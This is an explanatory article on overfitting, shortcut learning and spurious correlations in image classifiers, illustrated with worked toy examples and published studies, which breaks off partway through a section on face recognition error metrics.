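# Overfitting, spurious correlations, and the failures of face recognition on dark skin and self-driving cars in rain

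## What is overfitting, and what is mistaken for it?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Instead of writing rules, programmers supply examples with the right answers, and a training procedure adjusts the weights until the network's answers agree with those supplied. Such networks recognise faces for phones, shops and police forces, and detect pedestrians, lane markings and other vehicles for self-driving cars. Overfitting is a training failure in which the network fits its training examples so closely that its error is much higher on new examples from the same source.

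People often cite two failures as examples of overfitting. Face recognition systems make more mistakes on dark-skinned faces than on light-skinned ones, and self-driving cars fail in rain. Both look like overfitting because the systems do well in testing and badly in use, but several other faults produce the same pattern and need different fixes.

### Training error and test error

A network that sorts photographs into cats and dogs receives each photograph as a grid of numbers, one or more for each pixel. It multiplies and adds these numbers, layer after layer, using its weights, and produces a score for "cat" and a score for "dog". The loss is a single number that measures how far those scores are from the right answer. It is close to zero when nearly all the confidence goes to the correct label and large when it goes to the wrong one. For every weight, the training program works out whether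 a small increase would raise or lower the loss on a batch of examples, then moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this many thousands of times. This procedure is called gradient descent, and it uses only the training examples.

Training error is the share of those examples that the finished network gets wrong. Test error is the share it gets wrong among examples that played no part in training. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, set out the textbook version. Write D for the unknown source of examples, S for the training sample that came from it, and h for the trained model. Then L_S(h) is the fraction of S that h misclassifies, L_D(h) is the probability that h misclassifies a fresh example from D, and the generalisation gap is the difference:

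generalisation gap = L_D(h) − L_S(h)

Nobody can compute L_D exactly, since nobody has the whole of D, so test error stands in for it.

The definition has two limits. It assumes that new examples come from the same source as the old ones, and a small gap does not mean the model is good. A network that guesses between cat and dog is wrong half the time on both training and test photographs, so its gap is zero. This condition is called underfitting.

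### Ten readings and two curves

Suppose y always equals x, and an instrument measures y with an error of one unit, up or down at random. For the whole numbers x from 0 to 9, it reads 1, 0, 1, 4, 5, 4, 7, 6, 7 and 10. The task is to recover the rule from these ten readings.

A straight line has two adjustable numbers, a slope and a height. The line with the smallest average squared error on the ten readings is y = 0.99x + 0.05, which is very close to the true relationship. Its average squared error is 1.0, which is due to the instrument's noise. A ninth-degree polynomial (a constant plus terms in x, x² and so on up to x⁹) has ten adjustable numbers, enough to pass exactly through any ten such points, so its training error is zero.

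On new readings taken with the same instrument, halfway between the old ones, the line's average squared error is again 1.0, while the polynomial's is about 11.6. The gap between error on old and new readings is therefore zero for the line and about 11.6 for the polynomial. The polynomial has fitted the instrument's errors as if they were part of the rule, and it has to swing widely between the old readings to pass through every one. At x = 8.5, between readings of 7 and 10, it rises to 16.5, and at x = 0.5, between readings of 1 and 0, it falls to −3.4.

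Some added flexibility can help. In a similar exercise on other data, the programming notebook *curve over fitting.ipynb* fits curves of increasing degree. The fourth-degree curve has the lowest error on points kept out of the fitting. Beyond that degree, the error on those points grows while training error keeps shrinking towards zero. At degree nine, the curve passes through all ten training points, but its root-mean-square error on the other points is about 1,351.

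### Checks and cures

The basic check for overfitting is to keep some data out of training. Engineers usually split their data into a training set, a validation set for comparing settings, and a test set that they leave alone until the end. They need the test set because anyone who tries fifty settings and keeps the one with the best validation score has also fitted the model slightly to the validation set.

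Google's *Overfitting*, a page of the company's machine-learning course, describes the usual warning sign, which appears in a plot of training and validation loss as training proceeds. Both losses fall at first. If the validation loss then starts to rise while the training loss keeps falling or levels off, the network has probably begun to overfit. Early stopping means halting training at about that point and keeping the weights from then.

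Weight decay changes what training tries to minimise. In place of the loss alone, the program minimises

loss + λ × (the sum of the squares of all the weights)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. A curve that swings as the ninth-degree polynomial does needs large coefficients of opposite sign that nearly cancel at the training points and fail to cancel between them. The penalty makes such coefficients expensive. With λ too high the model cannot follow real structure either, so engineers choose it on the validation set. Regularisation is the general name for early stopping, weight decay and other devices that discourage a model from fitting every detail.

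More data also reduces overfitting, and often works best. With a hundred readings over the same range instead of ten, the polynomial's ten coefficients can no longer match every reading. By the standard least-squares formula (number of coefficients divided by number of readings, times the noise variance), the polynomial's average squared distance from the true line at the measured points falls from 1.0 to 0.1. Most of the swings between points would also disappear.

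All these remedies narrow the gap between error on the training data and error on new data of the same kind. If the training photographs all show streets by day, the validation photographs do too, and neither early stopping nor weight decay will reveal any weakness at night.

### Networks that fit everything and still generalise

Many modern networks fit their training data perfectly and still do well on new data, so they are exceptions to the rule of thumb that the ten readings suggest, that a model flexible enough to fit every example will overfit. Classical statistical learning theory supports a version of that rule. Its central theorem, as Sterkenburg and colleagues state it, is that a class of models is guaranteed a small gap between training error and error on new data, given enough examples from any source, if and only if the class has finite capacity. Capacity measures how freely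 the class can fit arbitrary data, and the guarantee grows stronger as capacity shrinks. Modern networks have so much capacity that the guarantee is too weak to be useful.

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) describes a well-known 2016 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues trained image networks on photographs with random labels. The networks fitted the labels, even though these contained no pattern to generalise from. The same kind of network generalised well when trained on the true labels. Both had the capacity to memorise, so capacity alone does not determine whether a network will overfit.

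Researchers call this benign overfitting, which is an awkward name. *Deep learning* (2021), a review of the statistical theory, notes that people use "overfitting" both for fitting data more closely than one should expect and for the poor accuracy that may follow. The review uses the word only for the close fit. If overfitting instead means a large gap between training and test error, benign overfitting is not overfitting.

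A related finding, double descent, describes how test error changes with a model's size. As engineers add weights to a model, test error first falls, then rises as the model starts to fit noise, and peaks near the point where the model can only just fit every training example. With still more weights, it falls again. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and classical bias variance trade* combined the textbook curve and this second fall into a single curve, though Wilson traces the effect back to papers by physicists and engineers from 1989 onwards.

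The ninth-degree polynomial is at the peak. It has ten adjustable numbers for ten points, so only one such curve fits them all, however contorted it is. A model with far more weights than it needs can fit the points in endless ways, and the outcome depends on which of these the training procedure tends to produce. Wilson reproduces the effect with a polynomial of degree 150 and a penalty that grows with the degree of each term. This polynomial fits simple data with a simple curve and can still fit pure noise exactly.

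Researchers dispute why large networks favour simple solutions. Wilson points to a theorem that, with high probability, test error is no greater than training error plus a term that grows with the compressed size of the trained model and shrinks with the number of examples. One such bound put the error of a network with millions of weights at no more than 16.6%, with at least 95% probability, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Sterkenburg and colleagues, in a draft of August 2026, object that accounts of this type rely on the word "simplicity" where the classical theory had a proof. The two positions may be closer than they sound. The bound is proven for any ranking of models fixed before the data come in, but it is useful only if the ranking happens to favour the model that training finds, and giving short descriptions a high rank rests on an assumption about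 the world.

Overfitting in large models is not always benign. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) distinguishes benign overfitting from tempered overfitting, in which fitting the noise does visible harm but leaves predictions roughly right, and from catastrophic overfitting, in which the model matches every training point and is wrong everywhere else. *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (2026) finds that overfitting is harmful in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise, even though theory borrowed from regression would predict that it is benign. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) cautions against expecting double descent when early stopping is used, and adds that it generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size. Establishing that a network has overfitted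 requires measuring its error on held-out examples, because a training error of zero is not enough evidence.

### Five faults under one name

Google's course page gives two causes of overfitting. One is an overly complex model, as in the polynomial example. The other is a training set that does not adequately represent real life, though calling this overfitting uses the term more loosely. A network trained only on daytime streets may do about as well on new daytime streets as on its training data, yet fail badly at night. More regularisation would help little, because the problem is distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it receives in use.

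Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, sort decision rules by the data they work on. Some rules fail even on the training data. Overfitted rules work on the training data but fail on an ordinary test set, which comes from the same source. Shortcuts work on both but fail on data that differ systematically from the training set, where only the intended rule still works. In their toy example, a small network easily told stars from moons on ordinary test images, but did no better than chance when an object's position in the image was no longer correlated with its shape.

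A shortcut relies on a spurious correlation, a link between some feature and the right answer that holds in the training data but not reliably in the world. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2022) formally defines a shortcut as a rule that has low loss on the training distribution but, on a shifted distribution, far higher loss than a sound rule would have. Researchers can find a shortcut by changing only the suspect feature. If a network no longer labels a cow "cow" when someone replaces the grass behind it with sand, the network was relying on the grass.

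Under-representation is a different fault, but averages hide it in much the same way. Suppose that 95% of the examples come from one group, on which a network errs 1% of the time, and 5% from another, on which it errs 20% of the time. The overall error is then 1.95%, which looks excellent. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, contrast the average loss, which ordinary training minimises, with the loss on the worst group. Worst-group accuracy is the corresponding score, measured on the group the network handles worst. A shortcut can also lower this score when a few test examples break the correlation, so a low score alone does not show which fault is present. Retraining with more examples of the neglected group is more informative.

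This problem can overlap with overfitting. A large network may memorise its few examples of the rare group and then fail on new ones, which meets the definition of overfitting within that group. The overall gap between training and test error can still be small, and adding more examples of that group helps most.

Training cannot make up for information the camera didn't record. An image of a pedestrian behind a smear of water on the lens, or of a face so underexposed that its features merge, may contain too little information for any network to use. Energy4Climate's course notes *Overfitting/Underfitting and Bias/Variance* define irreducible error as the error of the best model trained on unlimited data. This error is irreducible only for a given input. Better lighting, a longer exposure or a second sensor changes the input, and if the error then disappears, the recording was at fault.

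The remaining fault comes after recognition, in how the output is used. A car's software may detect an obstacle correctly but brake too late. A person may treat a list of possible face matches as an identification. Measuring the network's error again, on any data, would not reveal this fault, so the investigator has to look at what the system detected at the time and what happened next.

| Cause | Error on training data | Error on ordinary test data | Error on shifted data | Test that tells it apart |
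|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting proper | Very low | Much higher | High as well | Compare training error with error on held-out examples from the same source. More such examples, or stronger regularisation, should narrow the gap. |
| Learned shortcut | Low | Low on average | High wherever the spurious correlation breaks | Change only the suspect feature, such as the background, and see whether the answer changes. |
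| Under-representation | Low on average. In the rare group, low if the network memorised it, otherwise high. | Low on average, high in the rare group | High where the rare group is common | Measure error group by group, then add examples of the rare group and retrain. |
| Information lost at the sensor | High on degraded inputs, unless the network memorised them | High on degraded inputs, low on the rest | High where degraded inputs are common | More training examples leave the error in place. Better light or a second sensor on the same scene removes it. |
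| Wrong response to a correct detection | Low | Low | Low, as far as detection goes | Check the detections logged at the time. Feed correct detections to the rest of the system and see whether it still fails. |

The error columns are rarely enough to diagnose a failure without the last column. If the training set held no rainy images, then information lost at the sensor, a shortcut and under-representation would all produce low error on training data and ordinary test data, but high error in the rain.

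Published accounts of the face recognition problem label it differently. Geirhos and colleagues open their paper on shortcuts with a list of failures that includes high error rates on faces from minority groups. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, blames under-representation, saying that webcam face tracking in 2008 could not identify darker-skinned people because all the training data were of white-skinned people. The same failure would count as overfitting under the wording of Google's course page. MITRE's explanation is plausible, but the composition of the training set does not prove it. A webcam that recorded too little light from dark skin would have produced the same failure. To tell the two causes apart, someone would have to retrain the tracker on darker-skinned faces, or keep the tracker unchanged and turn up the lights.

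## How does a network come to rely on an irrelevant feature?

Suppose a programmer trains a network to tell cows from camels using 1,000 photographs, half of each animal. In 950 of them, the cows stand on grass and the camels on sand. In the other 50, the backgrounds are swapped. The animal's shape is enough to identify it in every photograph, but shape is hard to extract because a cow can face either way, lie down or stand half behind a fence. The network can recognise the background from just a patch of colour, and relying on it would give the right answer 95% of the time. The network will probably learn the background first, and it may never learn much about the animals.

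### What gradient descent does with an easy feature

Two weights are enough to show why. Let b be +1 for grass and −1 for sand, and let s be +0.1 for a cow's shape and −0.1 for a camel's. The smaller number is a crude stand-in for difficulty, since a feature that a network has yet to work out how to extract begins as a faint signal. The model computes

score = w_b × b + w_s × s

and answers "cow" when the score is positive. A photograph's margin is the score if it shows a cow, and minus the score if it shows a camel. The margin is therefore positive when the answer is right, and it grows with the model's confidence. The loss on one photograph is log(1 + e^(−margin)).

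Both weights start at zero, so every margin is zero and the average loss is log 2, about 0.69. At each step of gradient descent, each photograph changes the weights in proportion to 1/(1 + e^margin). This factor is 0.5 at the start, falls towards zero as the model gets the photograph confidently right, and rises towards one as the model gets it confidently wrong.

The 950 ordinary photographs push the background weight up and the 50 exceptions push it down. With a step size of 1, the first step raises the background weight by 0.95 × 0.5 − 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.45. The shape weight rises by only 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, which adds 0.005 to each margin. After this step, the model gets all the ordinary photographs right and all the exceptions wrong.

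While the shape contributes almost nothing, the background weight grows until the pushes from the two groups cancel, at log(0.95/0.05), or about 2.94. Each ordinary photograph then pushes with a force of 0.05 and each exception with a force of 0.95. The average loss has fallen by 71%, to about 0.20, even though the model barely uses the animals' shape. The average push towards the shape has also fallen, from 0.5 to 0.095, and half of that comes from the 50 exceptions.

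The push never reaches zero, so in this tiny model the shape eventually outweighs the background, after about 2,400 steps. Until then, accuracy is 95% overall and 0% on the exceptions. New photographs from the same source would give the same figures, so the generalisation gap is zero and the model is relying on a shortcut without overfitting. Early stopping, a standard cure for overfitting, could even make the shortcut permanent. Once the background weight has settled, the loss falls by less than 0.0001 a step, and a programmer watching the validation curve would see little reason to continue training.

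Relying on the background can also be the best policy for data from the same source. If a photograph shows a distant cow in mist, the grass is useful evidence. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off between a model's dependence on a spurious feature and its test loss, so some dependence can improve accuracy on ordinary test data. On other images, the same dependence can cause absurd errors. Geirhos and colleagues mention a network that could label an empty green hillside "a herd of grazing sheep". They add that very large datasets still contain many such correlations, because the links are often natural. Cows do mostly stand on grass, so collecting more photographs in the same way will not remove the correlation.

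### Simplicity bias and gradient starvation

Gradient descent tends to fit simple functions of the input before complicated ones. Researchers call this simplicity bias, and it is one of the proposed explanations for benign overfitting. When the simplest predictive feature is spurious, the same bias leads the network to rely on it as a shortcut.

Pezeshki and Lajoie (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, retell a thought experiment about a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every diagram. A network could bring its training loss to zero either by learning chess or by learning to follow the arrows. In their view, the harm is in failing to learn chess, since a network that had learned both could still play without the arrows.

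Gradient starvation is their name for the shrinking push in the cow example. The term comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which used it for frequent features that slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki and Lajoie gave it a formal definition. Let s_i be the strength of feature i in the training data, and z_j the network's response to feature j at the end of training. Feature i starves feature j if

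dz_j / d(s_i²) < 0

When two features of unequal strength are coupled, meaning that the same examples contain both, making one stronger leaves the network responding less to the other. This has been proved for a task with two classes and a network so wide that its output is approximately a linear function of its weights.

A small change in the training data can make a network rely on a single feature. Pezeshki and Lajoie trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two classes of points in a plane. At first no straight line could separate the classes, and the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. They then moved the points slightly, so that a straight line could just fit between the classes. The network now used the horizontal coordinate and ignored the vertical one. Training for longer, adding weight decay, or using a different version of gradient descent did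 not restore the curved boundary.

Another experiment trained networks to tell handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, with each digit coloured red or green. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so even a perfect reader of digits could score only 75%. Colour matched the label in 90% of one part of the training data and 80% of the other, but in only 10% of the test images. A network trained in the ordinary way scored 91.1% on the training images and 23.7% on the test images. A network trained on the same digits in grey scored 73.0% on the test, so the shapes could be learned when colour was absent.

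The training score also reflects some overfitting. Predicting from colour alone would have scored between 80% and 90%, and because so many labels were wrong, no combination of colour and shape could do better on average. The rest of the 91.1% must come from memorising particular images.

A similar result came from CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits in which most blond people are women. Only 1,387 of its about 162,000 training images show blond men. Pezeshki and Lajoie trained a network on these images to tell blond hair from dark. It was right 94.6% of the time on average, but only 40.4% on blond men, its worst group.

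Gradient starvation can also be useful. If the dominant feature is as reliable in use as in training, a network that neglects the weaker features has fewer ways to fit noise. Pezeshki and Lajoie suggest that this protects networks from overfitting. If so, the process that causes shortcuts also helps to prevent overfitting, which is a good reason not to use the two terms interchangeably.

### A proof without the linear approximation

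The linear approximation seriously limited the 2020 proof, because a network under it barely changes the features it extracts. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) removed this limitation in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, estimates each step from a random batch of examples.

The inputs are lists of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The right answer is +1 when the first two numbers differ and −1 when they agree, a rule known as exclusive or (XOR). Neither number predicts the answer by itself, so the network has to learn the combination. The third number is the shortcut, which the network can simply copy because it equals the right answer in all but a share λ of the examples. The other numbers are noise. The network has one hidden layer and receives a fresh batch at every step, so memorising examples would not help.

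Training goes through three stages:

- In a very short opening stage, each neuron's output weight and its weight on the third number come to have the same sign.
- The weight on the third number then grows exponentially. The XOR weights grow at a similar rate but from a far smaller start, smaller by a factor of about √d. By the end of this stage the network's answer is, for nearly all inputs, the third number.
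- For the rest of training, the examples that obey the shortcut have large margins and exert little push. The shortcut's growth slows, and the growth of the XOR weights almost stops.

By the theorem, accuracy approaches 100% on examples that follow the shortcut and 0% on the exceptions as d increases. By that point, the network has seen enough examples that it would have learned XOR if the third number had been noise.

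The proof requires small initial weights, large batches and, most importantly, a share of exceptions that shrinks to zero faster than 1/log d as d grows, so it doesn't cover a fixed share such as 5%. Only the analysis of the early stages of training, when the network first learns the shortcut, also applies to a fixed share. For the later stages, LaBonte and Muthukumar give simulations and a simplified calculation for one neuron.

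In the simulations, with d = 100 and ten neurons, the XOR weights stayed small when 10% of the examples were exceptions. When the share of exceptions was large enough, some neurons learned XOR at around step 500, but others kept the shortcut, and the network never fully discarded it. In the one-neuron calculation, the shortcut's margin settles at log((1 − λ)/λ), which for λ = 0.05 is the same 2.94 as in the cow example, and the true rule eventually overtakes it. The 2026 work therefore confirms gradient starvation in a network that learns features. Whether the true rule stays suppressed permanently depends on the number of exceptions and the length of training.

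### Many rules, one test score

The cow example had a definite answer, because the same data and starting weights always lead to the same model. Large networks start from random weights, and the starting point can affect which rule they learn.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that score about equally well on ordinary test data. The stars and moons that Geirhos and colleagues used are a simple example. A network could separate them by shape, by position or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller, and any of these rules would pass the ordinary test. Their fully connected network learned position. A convolutional network could not have taken that shortcut, because it applies the same small filters all over an image,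 so the network's design affected which rule it learned.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image network, on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, to see how much chance matters. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number a computer uses to generate its random choices. Their average accuracy on ordinary test images was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary images barely predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

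They found a similar pattern in medicine. Ten versions of a network that detects eye disease in diabetics differed only in the random start of their final training stage. Their accuracy varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. Ten versions of a skin-condition classifier also seemed to vary in how they handled different skin types, but the evidence is weak. Only one of the four skin types examined showed more variation than chance would easily explain (p = 0.03), and the paper calls the analysis exploratory. One of the darker types had only 109 images, too few to support a firm conclusion.

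D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases where the most accurate model for the training source has to use the spurious feature. One skin-cancer network relied on ink marks that surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks recorded a doctor's judgment, which may have drawn on information missing from the image, so they would be useful to the network whatever random seed was used in training. When the problem is underspecification, a better model already exists among those with equally good test scores, and the developers need a test that can identify it. But if the ink carries information that the skin doesn't, avoiding it may reduce accuracy on the old test set.

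### Memorising the exceptions

In the cow example, the 50 exceptions supplied half of the remaining push towards using the animal's shape. A large network can instead memorise them one by one, using details such as a fence post in one photo or a cloud in another. Once it has memorised them, they too stop supplying that push, so overfitting helps the shortcut persist.

The standard dataset for studying this reliance is Waterbirds, which consists of birds cut out of one collection of photographs and pasted onto landscapes from another. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds have water behind them and 95% of the landbirds have land. About 240 of the 4,795 training images break this pattern, and only about 55 of those show waterbirds on land. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds.

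Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, varied the size of models trained on Waterbirds and CelebA. On CelebA, the narrowest network misclassified 12.4% of its worst group in training and 25.6% in testing. Overparameterised networks, which have more weights than they need to fit every training image, misclassified none of that group in training but more than 60% in testing, although their average test error was lower.

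This jump is overfitting within a single small group. On Waterbirds, the best small model had a worst-group test error of 26.6%, while the models that fitted every training example had at least 42.4%. The Waterbirds experiment trained a simple classifier on top of a frozen network, so it is weaker evidence about networks trained end to end.

Sagawa and colleagues explain the pattern by how many examples a model has to memorise. Say a network can read the background reliably but misjudges the animal's shape in 200 of the 1,000 photographs. It then has 50 exceptions to memorise if it goes by the background and 200 if it goes by shape. Memorising takes extra weight, and in the linear models they analyse, training ends at the solution that fits every example with the smallest sum of squared weights, which is the one that uses the background. The argument depends on the true feature being noisier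 than the spurious one, because a network that could read every shape perfectly would have nothing to memorise.

Their simulations support this account. Making the model larger no longer did harm when they replaced the spurious feature with noise or made the groups equal in size. Their theorem covers a more extreme case, in which at least 99.95% of examples follow the correlation and the spurious feature is almost noise-free. A sufficiently large model then misclassifies at least two-thirds of the examples in its worst group.

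Larger networks are not always more prone to shortcuts. In those experiments, training gave the small groups extra weight so that every group counted equally in the loss. Without it, the worst group did badly at every size. In *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) took networks already trained on ImageNet and gave them ordinary training on Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy was 46% for ResNet-18, 63% for the larger ResNet-50 and 70% for ResNeXt, a related design. Two vision transformers, which divide an image into small patches and compare them with one another, scored 65% and 66%. On a set of skin-lesion images, however, ResNet-50 did worse than ResNet-18.

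The same researchers varied the share of exceptions in the training set while keeping its size fixed. They tested ResNet-18 on the same birds against both backgrounds, so that only the background changed.

| Exceptions within each class in training | Landbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on water | Waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 98% | 83% | 84% |
| 25% | 99% | 95% | 90% | 74% |
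| 5% | 99% | 78% | 91% | 46% |
| 0% | 99% | 34% | 94% | 22% |

With no exceptions in training, the network still correctly classified 34% of landbirds on water and 22% of waterbirds on land. Le and colleagues take this as evidence that it had learned something about birds. That seems correct, since a rule that used only the background would have scored zero. But both figures are well below the 50% expected from guessing, so when bird and background disagreed, the network usually followed the background. The 5% row also shows that the cow example is too all-or-nothing. A real network uses a mix of features, and in that row it scored well above zero on landbirds.

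Training accuracy in these experiments was close to 99%, but this does not prove that the networks memorised the exceptions, because the 55 waterbirds on land make up just over 1% of the training set. A network could get most of them wrong and still score nearly 99%. Sagawa and colleagues determined whether their models had memorised the exceptions by measuring training error within each group.

Memorisation can also create a shortcut. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) tested three datasets of at least 50,000 training examples each and found that one to three images with an artificial pattern could be enough for a network to link the pattern with their class. It measured the link by the share of test images for which adding the pattern noticeably raised the network's probability for that class. A higher probability may not change the network's answer, so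 these links can be much weaker than the ones in Waterbirds.

### How investigators catch a shortcut

A network's reliance on an irrelevant feature often first becomes visible when it is tested on data from a new source. Geirhos and colleagues recount the best-known medical case, which Zech and colleagues published in 2018. A network detected pneumonia well in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from hospitals that were new to it. It had learned to recognise the hospital system almost perfectly, for instance from a metal token that appears on the scan. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than others, so the network could guess reasonably well from the hospital alone.

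Suppose two hospitals each provide 100 scans, with 30 cases of pneumonia at the first and one at the second. A program that flags every scan from the first hospital catches 30 of the 31 cases without using any information about the lungs. It also raises 70 false alarms, and within either hospital it cannot tell which patients have pneumonia.

In 2021, DeGrave and colleagues reported a related failure in COVID-19 classifiers, which picked up traces of how each hospital had taken its X-rays instead of signs of disease. According to *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026), these studies firmly establish the behaviour, but not the mechanism inside the networks that produces it.

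Changing only one thing in an image is a more direct way to identify a shortcut than measuring a drop in accuracy at a new hospital, where patients and equipment differ in many ways. In the skin-lesion images that Le and colleagues studied, nearly half of the benign cases had coloured patches next to the lesion, and none of the malignant ones did. The researchers inserted patches into malignant test images. ResNet-18 recognised 57% of the malignant lesions without a patch and 37% with one. The two vision transformers recognised only 16% and 12% with patches.

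*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes planting a shortcut by adding a small patch to a growing share of the dog pictures in a training set of dogs, ships and cars. As the share rose, the network increasingly mistook ships with the patch for dogs. It also grew worse at recognising dogs without the patch, as one would expect if the patch had kept it from learning the dogs' real features.

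Such tests require someone to suspect the right feature. The 2024 survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out that choosing what to alter generally takes expert knowledge of the subject. When nobody suspects a particular feature, investigators often use heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that contributed most to the network's answer. Lapuschkin and colleagues used heatmaps to discover that a horse classifier relied on a source watermark, a line of text on many of the horse photographs that few people would have thought to test.

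In another famous example, which is often misunderstood, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a bad classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They chose training photographs in which the wolves had snow behind them and the huskies did not. They wanted to find out whether people would trust the classifier less after seeing which parts of the image it used. The case is evidence that explanations can expose a shortcut, but not of how often networks learn one by accident.

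Heatmaps have weaknesses of their own. Each one explains a single answer, and a person has to look at many of them and judge which regions are legitimate. Newer methods automate part of the work:

- *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) trains a second network to predict a suspect attribute, such as a patient's sex, and checks whether both networks rank the regions of the image in the same order of importance.
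- *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) discards parts of the image inside a vision transformer to find those that most affect the prediction.

*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) warns that comparing average rankings can miss a shortcut that moves around the image or appears in only some images. Methods that search a network for human concepts, such as age or scanner type, tend to make the opposite error. According to *ICON Decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026), they can flag a concept merely because it correlates with the outcome. For example, a network that detects a disease of old age itself might appear to detect age. Testing whether the network uses age still requires varying age while holding the signs of disease constant.

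### Where a shortcut sits in the network

If a few neurons carried the shortcut, engineers could delete them. Le and colleagues tested this idea with a measure that they call the neuron spurious score. For each image they draw a heatmap of the region to which a neuron responds, keep only its strongest part, and calculate what fraction of that part lies on the spurious feature, such as the coloured patch. The score is the average over N images:

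s_i = (1/N) × Σ_j (area of neuron i's region that lies on the spurious feature in image j ÷ total area of neuron i's region in image j)

A score of 0 means the neuron's region never overlaps the spurious feature, and a score of 1 means the region never extends beyond it. The calculation needs a mask that marks the spurious feature in each image, so it can locate only shortcuts that are already known.

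In ResNet-18 trained on the skin lesions, neurons in the last layer before the answer had scores from 0 to 0.8. Those above 0.7 responded consistently to the patch, those below 0.2 responded consistently to the lesion, and those in between responded to the patch in some images and the lesion in others. Cutting the connections from the neurons above 0.7 raised accuracy on malignant lesions with a patch from 37% to 40%. Refitting the final layer on equal numbers from each group gave 51% accuracy alone and 56% when combined with cutting the connections. Deleting neurons helped only a little, evidently because much of the shortcut was in neurons that also carried useful information. In vision transformers, Le and colleagues had difficulty finding a clear set of neurons that encoded only the spurious feature.

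*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (Konstantinov, 2025) compared networks trained on data containing a shortcut with networks trained on clean data, and estimated how much each layer contributed to the loss of accuracy. Layers throughout the network contributed, not only the last one. Layers near the input did so mostly by encoding the spurious feature, and layers near the output mostly by losing the real one. The pattern varied with the dataset and the design of the network, so a repair that works on one layer of one network may not work on another.

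## How much more often does face recognition err on dark-skinned faces?

A face recognition system has to handle people who were not in its training data, so it measures how alike the faces in two photographs are rather than choosing between fixed labels such as "cow" and "camel". It can err by matching two different people or by failing to match two photographs of one person. Large tests have found both errors more common in some groups than in others, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the algorithm, the type of error and a setting the operator chooses.

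### From a photograph to a match

A face recognition system first detects the face in a photograph, then usually crops and rotates it so that the eyes are in a standard position. A neural network converts the cropped face into an embedding, a list of numbers often several hundred long. Training adjusts the network's weights so that photographs of the same person give similar embeddings and photographs of different people give dissimilar ones. To compare two faces, the system calculates a similarity score from their embeddings and reports a match if the score is above the match threshold.

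A common choice of score is the cosine similarity:

similarity(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₃b₃ + …) / (length of a × length of b)

where the length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Suppose that embeddings had only three numbers, and that three photographs gave (0.6, 0.8, 0), (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8). Each list has length 1. The first two photographs have a similarity of 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, while the first and third have a similarity of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. With a threshold of 0.9, only the first two match. Companies use different scales, so a threshold of 0.8 in one product tells an operator nothing about where to set another.

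Face recognition software can fail before it compares any faces, by rejecting a face as unusable. Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, tested software from the Japanese company NEC on video from police cameras in London and Cardiff. The Cardiff cameras broke down in extreme heat, and the police replaced them with a single camera that recorded smaller faces at worse angles. The software recognised significantly fewer people until the testers relaxed its rules for what counted as a usable face. Relaxing the rules for the London video raised the overall share of correct recognitions from 85% to 89%, but also raised the share of false alerts from 0.25% to 0.30%.

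### Verification and database search

In one-to-one verification, the system checks whether a person is who they claim to be. A phone compares its user's face with the owner's, and a passport gate compares a traveller's face with the photograph in the passport. Two rates describe the errors at a given threshold:

- false match rate (FMR) = pairs of different people scoring above the threshold ÷ all pairs of different people
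- false non-match rate (FNMR) = pairs of photographs of one person scoring below the threshold ÷ all such pairs

A face recognition system can wrongly accept a stranger (a false match) or wrongly reject the right person (a false non-match). Raising the similarity score required for a match makes false matches rarer but false non-matches more common.

In a database search, also called one-to-many identification, the system compares one photograph with every photograph in a collection and returns a list of candidates. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches for people who are not in the database that still return at least one candidate. The true positive identification rate (TPIR) is the share of searches for people who are in the database that return the right person. Some police systems apply no similarity threshold and return the best few candidates every time,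 so a search for someone who is not in the database returns only wrong faces.

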